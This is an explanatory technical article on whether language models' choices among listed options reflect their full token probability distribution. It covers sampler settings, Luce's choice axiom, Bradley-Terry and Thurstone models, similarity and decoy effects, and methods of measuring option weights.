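# Do language models' choices among several options reflect the full output distribution or only the top option?

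## What is being asked when a language model picks from a list?

A large language model continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a much simpler procedure, the sampler, uses those probabilities to choose one. A person who asks a model to pick from a list therefore sees only the chosen option, and can't tell whether the other options were about as probable or had almost no chance of being picked.

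Economists and AI researchers ask models to pick from lists to find out what the models prefer, and people increasingly let models make real choices of this kind, including choices about money. Over many runs, a model could spread its picks across the options according to graded weights, or it could pick its favourite almost every time. Part of the answer follows from how samplers work and needs no experiment, but it is easy to mistake for a discovery about models.

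### From scores to a letter

The network's direct output at each step is a raw score for every token, the logit. The softmax turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, a study by two economists of how models choose between investment portfolios, write the rule with a temperature, here T:

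$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(u_i/T)}{\sum_{j}\exp(u_j/T)}$$

Here u_i is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Only differences between logits affect the probabilities, because a constant added to all of them cancels. The odds of token i over token j are exp((u_i − u_j)/T), which don't depend on any other token's logit.

A model is asked to choose a drink by replying with one letter: A for tea, B for coffee, C for juice or D for water. Suppose the logits of the four letters are 1.39, 1.10, 0.69 and 0, and every other token has a negligible probability. The exponentials of the logits are 4, 3, 2 and 1, which sum to 10, so at temperature 1 the probabilities are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

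If the model is asked once, it replies with a single letter, which is A (tea) with probability 0.4. The most probable option is therefore chosen less than half the time, and a reply of A does not distinguish this model from one that gives tea 0.99. If the model is asked a hundred times, each time in a fresh conversation, the counts will be near 40, 30, 20 and 10. They will rarely match exactly, since the count for tea has a standard deviation of about 5, and a tally of 44, 27, 21 and 8 would be unremarkable. Under greedy decoding, where the sampler always takes the most probable token, all hundred answers would be A, even if tea led coffee by only 0.26 to 0.25.

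Temperature moves the sampler between these cases. A temperature of 0.5 divides the logits by 0.5, which squares the ratios between the options' probabilities, so 4:3:2:1 becomes 16:9:4:1. As the temperature falls towards zero, the top token's probability approaches 1, which is the greedy limit. As the temperature rises, the probabilities across the whole vocabulary approach equality.

Most samplers also truncate the distribution: they discard the less probable tokens and rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) introduced top-p in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* because sampling from GPT-2's full distribution produced incoherent prose. The cause was tens of thousands of improbable tokens, which together had enough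 probability to disrupt a long passage. They preferred top-p to top-k because the number of sensible continuations varies. A small k removes reasonable words when the distribution is flat, and a large k keeps bad ones when it is peaked.

What these settings do to the same four logits is simple arithmetic:

| Sampler setting | Tea | Coffee | Juice | Water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no truncation | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
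| Temperature 2 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| Temperature 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 1, top-k = 2 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 1, top-p = 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.6, top-k = 20, top-p = 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0 |

The last row uses the settings that *DoubtLess* (Luo and Chen, 2026) gives as the recommended values for Qwen3, a model family from Alibaba, when the model reasons before answering. The paper describes a sampler that applies temperature first, then top-k, then top-p. On the drinks menu, a temperature of 0.6 lowers water's probability from 0.10 to just under 0.05. The other three drinks now total 0.951, which is enough to reach the top-p threshold, so the sampler excludes water. A user could ask ten thousand times and never see it, even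 though its original probability was one in ten. Water would have remained an option if the sampler had applied top-p before temperature.

Truncation that helps with long prose can thus remove a minority choice, and the user may not know that truncation is on. Anthropic's *Release Notes* (2025) record that the company lowered the default top-p in its API from 0.999 to 0.99 for all Claude models in May 2025. This changes nothing for the drinks, but it matters for a two-option menu split 0.995 to 0.005. The rare option appears about once in two hundred runs under the old default and never under the new one, because the favourite's probability alone exceeds the 0.99 cutoff.

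### What holds by construction

When the answer is one token, the temperature is 1 and the sampler truncates nothing, each answer is a random draw from the model's token distribution. Over many runs, the share of answers that go to each option converges on the probabilities in the first row of the table. An experiment that confirms this only tests the sampler's random number generator. In this narrow sense, every model's choices reflect the full distribution, even when the model gives tea a probability of 0.9999.

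Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *D-Models and E-Models*. They gave eight models a target distribution over a few digits, asked each for a long list of digits that followed it, and compared each digit's frequency in the list with its average token probability across the steps. The two differed by at most about 0.04 per digit, and often by less than 0.01. Sampling guarantees this agreement. But models such as Qwen-2.5 put nearly all the probability on one digit at almost every step, and their lists were mixed because the favoured digit changed from step to step. Each entry depended on the entries before it. Asking for a hundred picks in one reply is therefore a different experiment from running the model a hundred separate times, and a varied list is not evidence that the model spread its probability over several digits at any single step.

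The guarantee has limits even for separate runs. The softmax covers the whole vocabulary, so some probability can fall on tokens that name no option. Buchanan and Foster found that most of their twelve models put nearly all their probability on the option letters, but Llama 3.1 70B put about a quarter of its probability elsewhere. Its choice shares among valid answers are therefore shares of the remaining three quarters. The guarantee also doesn't extend to answers that take several tokens. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared first-token probabilities with the answers that models wrote out in full, and found large mismatches between the two for instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests.

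Under the softmax formula, the odds between two tokens depend only on their own two logits, so removing juice and water inside the sampler, as top-k = 2 does, leaves the odds of tea to coffee at 4 to 3. If juice and water are removed from the question instead, the model reads a different text and computes new logits for every token. The softmax formula doesn't determine those logits, so the odds may change.

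### What an experiment has to find out

A softmax over four options can produce probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, or 0.997 for one option and almost nothing for the other three. A gap of 1 between two logits means odds of 2.7 to 1, and a gap of 5 means odds of 148 to 1. Whether a model's picks look graded therefore depends on whether the options' logits lie within a unit or two of each other, which is determined by training rather than by the sampler.

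It is also an open question whether a model's choices among the four drinks agree with its choices between pairs. If the drinks keep their weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 whatever else is on the menu, the model should pick tea over coffee 57% of the time and tea over water 80% of the time in two-option questions. Luce's choice axiom, the simplest rule for relating menus of different sizes, requires these percentages. But a model could also pick tea over coffee 99% of the time when only those two are offered and still split 4 to 3 between them in the larger menu.

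The distribution may also change with the wording, the order or the set of options. Buchanan and Foster rightly point out that a consistent ranking and stable odds are guaranteed by construction within one prompt but are empirical claims across prompts. In one of their checks, a model chose between two identical portfolios labelled A and B, so any preference had to come from something other than the portfolios' contents. The check scored the evenness of the split from 0 to 1, and Qwen3 14B averaged 0.001, a score that corresponds to about 99.95% of the probability on one option.

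### Three distributions under one name

When people speak of "the model's distribution over the options", they may mean any of three things.

The first is the distribution over the next token given one fixed prompt, as in the drinks example. With an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, a researcher can compute this distribution exactly in a single pass. It is specific to that prompt, including the order of the list.

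Many current models write a reasoning trace before they answer, a text that they generate to themselves, and with it comes the distribution over final answers. Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, write the probability of answer a to question x as a sum over all the traces z that the model might have produced:

$$m(a \mid x) = \sum_{z} \pi(z \mid x)\,\pi(a \mid x, z)$$

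The first factor is the chance of the trace, and the second is the chance of the answer given that trace. Suppose 40% of traces lead to tea, 30% to coffee, 20% to juice and 10% to water, and each trace makes its answer practically certain. Across many runs, the final answers are as graded as in the original example, but each run shows only one trace, and its token distribution at the moment of answering is nearly all on one letter. Something similar happened in *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), in which vision-language models, which read images as well as text, answered 200 mathematical questions over several rounds with their earlier traces and answers still in context. After one round, the probability they gave to their next answer rose to near-certainty. According to the paper, the same pressure towards certainty exists within one ordinary trace but is weaker.

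A model's answer can still change partway through a reasoning trace. In *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026) stopped traces at various points, let the model finish many times from each point, and counted the answers. In one of their examples, 12 led at first but then lost support to 18, so measuring the probabilities too early would have missed the eventual favourite.

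A probability read after the trace is not entirely reliable either. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) examined cases in which Qwen3-32B reasoned to the correct letter and then gave a wrong one. In 84% of them, the correct letter was still the most probable at the position right after the trace. The paper concludes that something between that position and the written letter overrides the distribution. Some of the mismatch could be sampling luck, since cases chosen for their wrong answers will include unlucky draws. The result is still a reason not to treat the probe and the answer as the same thing.

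Greedy decoding and temperature also affect the answer differently when the model writes a trace first. Suppose that one trace leading to tea has probability 0.4, three traces leading to coffee have probability 0.2 each, and all four differ from the first token. Coffee is the more probable answer, at 0.6, but greedy decoding always returns tea because the tea trace is the most probable single trace. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the ratios between the probabilities of traces, not answers, which raises tea from 40% to 57%. For the same reason, Arzhantsev and colleagues object to methods that sharpen the distribution over whole outputs, and they sharpen the distribution over answers instead.

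Several commercial models give users these final answers by default and allow little control over the sampler. Anthropic's *Migration guide* states that Claude Opus 5 reasons before answering unless the user turns this off, which is possible only at the high effort setting or below. It also states that the model rejects any non-default temperature, top-p or top-k. The evidence for OpenAI's models is more informal and comes from two threads on the company's forum. In *GPT-5 models*, a developer quotes an error message saying that a GPT-5 model accepts only temperature 1. *Request for Compatibility Matrix* reports that GPT-5.2 accepts a temperature and a top-p when its reasoning effort is "none".

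The last distribution is the one over answers pooled across option orders and prompt wordings. Researchers pool answers to separate the weight a model gives tea from the effect of listing tea first. But pooling near-certain distributions can produce a graded one. Suppose a model strongly favors whichever option is listed first. It picks tea over coffee with probability 0.98 when tea is first and 0.05 when coffee is first. The average is 0.515, which looks like indifference, although the model was close to certain in both prompts. Buchanan and Foster instead average the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. Those are about +4 and −3 here, so the average is about 0.5 and the corrected probability of tea is 0.62. If being listed first adds the same amount to an option's log-odds in either order, this is the better estimate of the model's preference between the drinks, though neither prompt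 produced that probability.

### A preference from a few answers

All of these problems affect claims about a model's preference that rest on three answers. In the drinks example at temperature 1, tea is chosen at least twice in three answers only 35% of the time. Coffee is chosen at least twice 22% of the time, and all three answers differ 30% of the time. Greedy decoding makes the answers agree, but the second and third add no information. Running one prompt a thousand times gives precise shares, but doesn't show whether tea would still lead if it were listed last.

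The full distribution has practical consequences when many people use the same model. A model that gives tea a probability of 0.4 and one that gives it 0.99 can both be described as preferring tea. Sampled at temperature 1, however, the first would pick something else for about six users in ten, while the second would pick tea for nearly everyone.

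## What do choices between pairs predict about a choice among more options?

A model's choices between two options predict its choices among more options only if some rule connects the two kinds of choice. Researchers need such a rule because two-option questions are easy to ask and analyse, but users often give models longer lists.

### Luce's choice axiom

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed his choice axiom in the late 1950s. Write P(a, A) for the probability that a chooser picks option a from menu A, and let B be a smaller menu that contains a and lies wholly inside A. The axiom requires

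$$P(a, A) = P(a, B)\,P(B, A)$$

Here P(B, A) is the probability that the pick from A is one of the options in B. In the example of four drinks with weights 4, 3, 2 and 1, B can be the two hot drinks, tea and coffee. Together they get 0.7 of the picks from the full menu, and tea gets 4/7 of the picks when only those two are available. The product is 0.4, which is tea's share of the picks from the full menu.

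If B is just the pair {a, b}, the axiom gives one equation for a and another for b. Both contain the factor P(B, A), which cancels on division:

$$\frac{P(a, A)}{P(b, A)} = \frac{P(a, \{a,b\})}{P(b, \{a,b\})}$$

The right-hand side does not depend on the rest of the menu, so the odds of tea over coffee stay at 4 to 3 whatever else is available. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives. Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2021) prove in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* that the axiom is equivalent to constant odds across all menus where the odds are defined. They are undefined only when the chooser never picks either option from the menu.

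The option weights follow in one more step. Let U be the menu of everything, and suppose that every option has some chance in it. Rearranging the axiom gives P(a, S) = P(a, U) / P(S, U) for any smaller menu S. If each option's weight v is its share of U, this becomes the ratio rule:

$$P(a, S) = \frac{v_a}{\sum_{b \in S} v_b}$$

Multiplying every weight by the same number doesn't change the predictions, so weights of 40, 30, 20 and 10 are equivalent to 4, 3, 2 and 1. If v is an option's weight and u = ln v, the ratio rule is the softmax of u at temperature 1, but it also requires each option's weight to stay the same when the prompt offers a different set of options.

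### From pairs to menus

With two options, the ratio rule becomes the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \frac{v_a}{v_a + v_b} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(u_a - u_b))}$$

The log-odds of a over b are then u_a − u_b, and they add along a chain of comparisons. If tea beats coffee at odds of 4 to 3 and coffee beats juice at 3 to 2, tea must beat juice at 2 to 1, or 67% of the time. Choice theorists call this the product rule, and a researcher could use it to predict the last result without asking about tea and juice. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models from people's votes between two anonymous answers, relies on this rule. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) explain in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* that one score per model fixes how often any model should beat any other.

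Choices between pairs can be enough to predict choices from a larger menu under Luce's rule without testing the rule itself. Suppose a researcher compares water with each of three other drinks and finds that tea wins 80% of the time, coffee 75% and juice 67%. Weights of 4 for tea, 3 for coffee, 2 for juice and 1 for water fit these figures, but some set of weights would fit any three percentages strictly between 0 and 100. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024), in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection*, call this a star design and note that it is common in experimental economics and psychology. It can't refute Luce's rule because the comparisons never form a loop. But the weights determine the rule's predictions for every other menu of these drinks. When all four are offered, it predicts 40% for tea, 30% for coffee, 20% for juice and 10% for water. To test the rule,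 the researcher has to add the full menu or another pair, such as tea against coffee.

A useful test can work with only some of the pairs and menus. Suppose tea beats water more often than coffee beats water, yet coffee is chosen more often than tea from a menu of tea, coffee and juice. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm show that no set of weights can produce both results, even without data on a direct choice between tea and coffee.

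The rule also extends to complete rankings. In the Plackett-Luce model, which *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) reviews, the chooser picks a top option, then repeatedly picks the next from those that remain. For the drinks, the most likely ranking is tea, coffee, juice, water, but its probability is only 4/10 × 3/6 × 2/3, or about 0.13, although the weights clearly favour tea.

### Utility plus noise

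L. L. Thurstone had described pair choices differently in 1927. In his account, each option has a fixed value, random noise shifts that value on every occasion, and the chooser takes the option with the highest resulting value. His best-known version, Case V, uses normally distributed noise with the same variance for every option.

The two theories make almost the same predictions for pairs. Suppose again that tea beats coffee 57.1% of the time and coffee beats water 75% of the time. Luce's rule predicts that tea beats water 80.0% of the time, and Case V predicts 80.4%. An experiment would need tens of thousands of answers to detect this difference.

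Luce's rule follows exactly if the noise instead has a Gumbel (double exponential) distribution, which has a longer tail on the high side. *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* (Yellott, 1977) gives a short proof and credits the result to Holman and Marley. The result applies directly to logits.

A Gumbel random number G is −ln Y, where Y is an exponentially distributed waiting time with an average of 1. Adding G to logit u_i gives

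$$u_i + G_i = -\ln\!\left(\frac{Y_i}{v_i}\right), \qquad v_i = \exp(u_i)$$

The option with the largest noisy logit is therefore the one with the smallest Y_i / v_i. This quantity is also a waiting time, for an event that happens at rate v_i. One can picture a bell for each drink, with tea's bell ringing four times an hour on average, coffee's three times, juice's twice and water's once. The winner is the drink whose bell rings first. To find option i's chance, multiply the density of its bell ringing at time t by the probability that every other bell is still silent, and add up over all times:

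$$\int_0^\infty v_i\, e^{-v_i t} \prod_{j \neq i} e^{-v_j t}\, dt = \frac{v_i}{\sum_j v_j} = \frac{\exp(u_i)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j)}$$

This is the softmax, so sampling at temperature 1 chooses each option with the same probability as adding Gumbel noise to the logits and taking the maximum. For another temperature T, the noise has to be T times as large. As T falls to zero, the noise disappears and the procedure becomes greedy decoding. The equivalence only concerns how often each option wins, and isn't evidence that anything in the network resembles a wavering judgment about tea.

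Yellott also asked whether noise distributions other than the Gumbel could reproduce Luce's rule. Some can for choices between pairs, although they are contrived. If the rule must also hold for choices among three options, only the Gumbel works, provided that the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every option. Pair choices alone, however many are recorded, therefore don't determine how the same chooser would choose when a third option is added.

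### The sensitivity exponent

One simple way for menus to differ from pairs is for the options to keep their order and relative spacing while the choices become sharper or flatter. Suppose the pair choices follow Bradley-Terry with values u, and that in a larger menu every gap between values is g times as large, or equivalently the noise is g times smaller. The softmax then gives

$$P(a, A) = \frac{\exp(g\,u_a)}{\sum_{b \in A}\exp(g\,u_b)} = \frac{v_a^{\,g}}{\sum_{b \in A} v_b^{\,g}}$$

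The sensitivity exponent g is the power to which the pairwise weights have to be raised to reproduce the menu shares. With pairwise weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the shares are:

| Exponent g | Tea | Coffee | Juice | Water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| 1 (Luce's axiom) | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.003 |
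| 10 | 0.95 | 0.05 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| Very large | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the model picks tea over coffee 57% of the time when asked about those two alone. With g = 4, someone who had seen only the pair choices would expect the model to pick water in one answer out of ten, but it does so in about one out of 350.

The exponent has the same arithmetic as a temperature of 1/g, but it measures something else. Lowering the sampler's temperature sharpens the pairs as well as the menu. At a temperature of 0.25, tea would beat coffee 76% of the time in a two-option question, the pairwise weights would come out as 256, 81, 16 and 1, and g would still be 1. For one-token answers without truncation, a temperature common to both kinds of question cancels, because g is a ratio of log-odds:

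$$g = \frac{\ln\,[P(a, A)/P(b, A)]}{\ln\,[P(a,\{a,b\})/P(b,\{a,b\})]}$$

Any two options in the menu give an estimate of the exponent, and these estimates should all agree if a single exponent describes the chooser. Tea and water give a more reliable estimate than tea and coffee, because when a pair is nearly even the denominator is close to zero and small errors have a large effect. If tea and coffee give an exponent of 4 while juice and water give 1, something more specific than general sharpening has happened.

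This exponent is derived from Luce's rule, not from results on language models. The closest published quantity comes from Bakshi and colleagues, who asked language models to judge two or three anonymous answers to the same prompt. They fitted a choice model with a multiplier on the answers' scores, which they set to 1 for pairs and estimated for menus of three. Their model accounted separately for position effects, occasional random picks and extra competition between related answers, so the multiplier measures the sharpening that remains after those corrections, while g as defined here would include all of these effects.

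### A chooser that always takes its favourite

A model that always picks its top-ranked option can satisfy Luce's axiom, so agreement with the axiom doesn't show that a model's choices follow graded weights. For example, a chooser might rank tea above coffee, coffee above juice and juice above water, and always take the highest-ranked drink available. It chooses tea from all four with probability 1. The axiom requires this to equal the probability that it chooses tea from tea and coffee (1) times the probability that its choice from the full menu is one of those two (also 1). For juice, with juice and water as the smaller menu, the calculation is 0 = 1 × 0. The axiom holds in every other case too, so a model under greedy decoding satisfies it exactly if its ranking stays the same from menu to menu.

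The ratio rule seems to exclude such a chooser because its derivation assumed positivity, meaning that every option has some chance of being chosen. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show that without positivity, the axiom implies a chooser who first keeps only the best options according to a consistent ranking, then uses Luce weights to choose among them. If there are no ties for best, the weights have no effect.

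Luce's 1959 wording doesn't close this gap. Horan recounts in *Extended Luce Rules* that Luce added a clause for pairs in which one option always loses. The clause requires that removing that option leave the choice among the remaining options unchanged. A chooser that always takes its favourite also satisfies this clause.

Some choosers fall between the two extremes. Echenique and Saito (2017), in *General Luce Model*, describe Alice, who usually but not always picks wine over beer, sometimes picks soda over beer, and never picks soda when wine is available. Luce's ratio rule can't represent her choices. Soda would need a weight of zero to never beat wine, but then it could never beat beer either. Echenique and Saito's model lets an option have zero probability in some menus and a positive weight in others.

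Truncated sampling can make a model's choices violate Luce's axiom even when its underlying probabilities obey it. Suppose a model chooses among four drinks with top-p set to 0.79, so the sampler keeps only the most probable options needed to reach a total of 0.79. Between tea and water, tea has a probability of 0.8, so the model never chooses water. Between coffee and water, coffee has a probability of 0.75, so the sampler keeps both and the model chooses water 25% of the time. When all four drinks are available, the other three total 0.9, and the model again never chooses water. A researcher who saw only the answers might attribute this pattern to the model's preferences rather than to the sampler.

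An experiment supports the claim that menu choices follow graded weights only if the pair choices are mixed, with each option winning some of the time, and the exponent g is close to 1. If every pair goes 100 to 0, the pair log-odds are infinite and g is undefined. If the pairs are mixed but g is 10, the favourite gets almost all the menu choices. If tea beats coffee in 99% of their pair choices but only by 4 to 3 on the larger menu, g is far below 1, at about 0.06.

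A count of zero is weak evidence that an option never wins. An option with a probability of 0.02 has a 36% chance of not appearing in 50 runs. Horan notes that Luce named small samples as a possible source of zeros. Even if tea wins all 50 of its comparisons with water, the true odds could be 20 to 1 or 20,000 to 1, which imply very different shares in the larger menu.

### Near-copies

The most famous objection to Luce's axiom concerns similar options. The economist Gérard Debreu raised it in a 1960 review of Luce's book, and Ragain and Ugander (2016) retell his example in *Pairwise Choice Markov Chains*. A listener chooses between a Debussy quartet and two recordings of the same Beethoven symphony under different conductors. The listener chooses each Beethoven recording over the Debussy with the same probability, but prefers one Beethoven recording to the other. Under Bradley-Terry this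 is impossible, because equal odds against the Debussy imply equal weights and therefore a 50–50 split between the Beethovens.

Later writers replaced the recordings with a red bus and a blue bus. A commuter who is indifferent between a car and a red bus takes each half the time. If the bus company adds a blue bus that differs only in color, Luce's rule gives each vehicle a third of the trips, so the car's share falls from a half to a third. Most people would expect the car to keep its half and the two buses to share the other half.

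Amos Tversky's elimination by aspects, from 1972, predicts the result that most people expect. The chooser picks a feature at random, with more important features more likely to be picked, and discards every option that lacks it, repeating this until one option is left. If no two options share a feature, the first feature picked leaves only one option and the result is the same as Luce's, but the two theories' predictions can differ when options share features.

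In one example, tea and coffee have weights of 4 and 3 and share no features, and a second cup of the same tea is then added to the options. Luce's rule gives the new cup a weight of 4, so the total rises from 7 to 11. Under elimination by aspects, the chooser still selects a tea feature with probability 4/7 and a coffee feature with probability 3/7. If the chooser selects a tea feature, both cups of tea remain, and the chooser picks between them at random.

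| Menu and theory | Coffee | First tea | Second tea | Coffee to first tea | Coffee to all tea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the copy | 0.43 | 0.57 | – | 3 to 4 | 3 to 4 |
| With the copy, Luce | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 3 to 4 | 3 to 8 |
| With the copy, elimination by aspects | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 3 to 2 | 3 to 4 |

The difference between the two rules' predictions, measured in log-odds, doesn't depend on the starting weights. Luce's rule predicts that the log-odds of coffee against the first tea stay the same, while the log-odds of coffee against all tea fall by ln 2, about 0.69 nats. Elimination by aspects predicts that the log-odds of coffee against the first tea rise by ln 2, while the log-odds of coffee against all tea stay the same. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) applied this test to a commercial decision model,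 whose results fell between the two predictions.

The test works only if the experimenter duplicates some options and not others. With two cups of tea and two of coffee, both theories leave coffee's total at 3/7. Yellott considered this kind of equal duplication, with equal numbers of identical cups of coffee, cups of tea and glasses of milk, and argued that it should not change each drink's share. Among models that give every option independent noise of the same shape, only the Gumbel version has this property, so Thurstone's model, which uses normal noise, lacks it.

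Many models in Chatbot Arena are versions or sizes of one another, so its votes provide large-scale human evidence on near-copies. In Bakshi and colleagues' analysis of 1.8 million votes, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their decisive votes, while their results against shared opponents implied 60.3%. Across the dataset, the log-odds were 1.37 times what Bradley-Terry predicts for two versions of one model, 1.26 times for two sizes of one generation, and 1.12 times for other models from the same lab.

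Correlated noise would explain the pattern. If two similar answers gain or lose appeal for the same reasons, the shared part cancels when a voter compares them, leaving a small but consistent difference. In Thurstone's model, a multiplier of 1.37 corresponds to a noise correlation of 0.47, if unrelated models have none. However, the effect for versions drops to 1.21 when the analysis counts all ties. Bakshi and colleagues also can't rule out that voters differ in their tastes for features that related models share, in which case the pattern could come from pooling many people's choices rather than from any one person's.

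Estimating weights from near-copy pairs alone would exaggerate the differences between the near-copies, so the weights would predict the wrong shares for a mixed menu. There is less direct human evidence from larger menus. In PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people rated two to four model answers on one screen, only one pair of versions, Claude 2.0 and 2.1, shows a clear red-bus shift.

### Decoys and compromises

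Luce's rule and elimination by aspects both predict that adding an option can't increase another option's share, a property choice theorists call regularity. It holds for any chooser that picks the option with the highest noisy value, as long as the values don't depend on which other options are offered. If tea has the highest value among four drinks on some occasion, it would also have the highest value in any smaller set of those drinks that includes it.

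Adding an option can even make people more likely to choose one that was already available. Suppose a shop sells a cheap pair of headphones with a ten-hour battery and a more expensive pair with a twenty-hour battery. It then adds a third pair that costs more than either and lasts eighteen hours. Nobody has a reason to buy the third pair, since the twenty-hour pair costs less and lasts longer, but adding it can draw buyers from the cheap pair to the twenty-hour pair. Huber, Payne and Puto reported this attraction effect in 1982. The added option, or decoy, has to be worse on both price and battery life than one of the original pairs but not the other. Here, the decoy still has a longer battery life than the cheap pair.

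In the compromise effect, the new option is extreme rather than inferior. If the shop adds a very expensive pair with a forty-hour battery, the twenty-hour pair becomes the middle choice, and buyers can become more likely to choose it over the cheap one. Rajput and colleagues list both effects among the known departures from Luce's rule in people, along with the similarity effect. In the similarity effect, a new option takes its share mainly from options like it.

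These effects can work in opposite directions. A new option that resembles the twenty-hour pair should take buyers from it if the two are close rivals, but increase its buyers if the new option is plainly worse. An experiment that averages over many added options could therefore find no overall change in the odds even if individual additions changed them substantially. Context effects can also distort the sensitivity exponent. If a decoy raises tea's share relative to coffee, those two drinks will give an exponent above 1, while juice and water will still give 1.

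Ragain and Ugander propose a different way to predict menu shares from pair choices, one that does not assume regularity. They imagine a marker that moves between options, going from a to b at a rate that can be set to the probability that b beats a in a pair. An option's menu share is the fraction of time the marker spends there in the long run. When the pair probabilities follow Bradley-Terry, this gives exactly Luce's rule. In a game like rock-paper-scissors, where each option beats one rival 90% of the time and loses to the other 90% of the time, each option gets a third of the menu share. Scissors' share therefore rises from 10% against rock alone to 33% when paper is added.

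This model predicted people's choices of transport for commuting and shopping trips in San Francisco significantly better than a model built on Luce's rule. Ragain and Ugander chose datasets already known to violate the rule, so the result doesn't show how common such violations are. It also doesn't show whether similarity, decoys or some other influence led these travellers to violate the rule.

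## How are the weights of the options measured?

Researchers estimate a model's option weights in six main ways. They read the probabilities of the option labels, compute the probability of each option's full text, count how often the model picks each option when asked repeatedly, fit weights to its choices between pairs of options, ask it a yes/no question about each option, or ask it to state the probabilities. These methods measure related but different things, and the same model can appear to spread its weight across several options under one method and put nearly all of it on one option under another.

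The methods also differ in how much work they take, mostly depending on the number of options. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked models to weigh 300 US airports as destinations for a traveller. A list that long rules out some methods that work easily for four drinks. The counts below are for one option order and one wording.

| Method | Four drinks | 300 airports |
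|---|---|---|
| Label probabilities | 1 prompt | 1 prompt, if every option has a one-token label |
| Full option text | 4 texts to score | 300 texts, up to 900 model passes |
| Repeated answers | hundreds of answers | thousands of answers |
| Pairwise choices | 6 pairs | 44,850 pairs |
| Yes/no questions | 4 questions | 300 questions |
| Stated probabilities | 1 answer | 1 answer |

### Label probabilities

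Label read-out starts with a prompt that lists the options as A, B, C and D and asks for one letter. The researcher runs the model once and takes each letter's probability as the next token. A letter can have several token forms, such as "A" with and without a space before it, so the researcher adds these together and then divides by the total for all the letters. If V_a is the set of tokens that count as option a, the calculation is

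$$M = \sum_{b}\sum_{t \in V_b} P(t \mid x), \qquad q(a) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{t \in V_a} P(t \mid x)$$

Here q(a) is the estimated share of option a, M is the total probability of all valid labels, and 1 − M is the probability of any other output.

Suppose the forms of A (tea) have a total probability of 0.30, those of B 0.225, those of C 0.15 and those of D 0.075. M is then 0.75, and dividing by it gives shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. This division assumes that the remaining 0.25 would split between the drinks in the same proportions. But tea's true share is 0.55 if all of that 0.25 belongs to replies that open with some other word and end by choosing tea, and 0.30 if none of it does. Researchers should therefore report M next to the shares. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) computes letter probabilities before and after this division, and notes that neither version gives the probability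 of the final answer a model writes after reasoning.

The great advantage of label read-out is that it can measure odds too extreme to measure by sampling. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found gaps of more than 14 nats, or odds of over a million to one, between GPT-4o's two most probable tokens on some prompts. No realistic number of repeated answers would distinguish those odds from ten thousand to one.

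The method typically errs by treating the first token as the answer when it isn't one. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, distinguish two cases. In misalignment, the model opens with something other than a label, as in "I believe the answer is A". In misinterpretation, the first token matches a label but is used as an ordinary word, as in "A possible answer could be C". A low M indicates misalignment, but M can be close to 1 when there is misinterpretation.

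In 2024, *My Answer is C* reported that the first-token choice differed from the written answer on 66% of opinion questions for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and on 13% for the 70-billion version. Refusals caused many of the mismatches, because a model that declines to answer still gives every letter some probability. The prompt could also distort the measurement. When it included a sample question with the answer C, the first-token method selected C about 85% of the time for the 70-billion version.

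*Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) then showed that written answers were steadier than first-token choices when the two disagreed. For Gemma 7B, they disagreed on 57% of knowledge questions. The written answers were right 51% of the time and the first-token choices 30%. Some of the disagreement arose because Gemma usually began with the word "Answer:" and Llama 2 with a space, but reading a later token helped only slightly. For Mistral 7B, which mostly followed the instruction to reply with a letter, the two methods disagreed on 10% of questions and were about equally steady.

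Later work fixed much of this. Cappelletti and colleagues put a fixed opening such as "The correct option is:" at the start of the model's reply and read the probabilities after it. This raised the average accuracy of each of eight instruction-tuned models across their benchmarks by 1.8 to 25.9 percentage points. Gemma 2 9B gained the most, and its score on a broad knowledge test rose from 34% to 72%. Changing only the instructions in the prompt raised that score to 70%, but it made models worse on some other tests.

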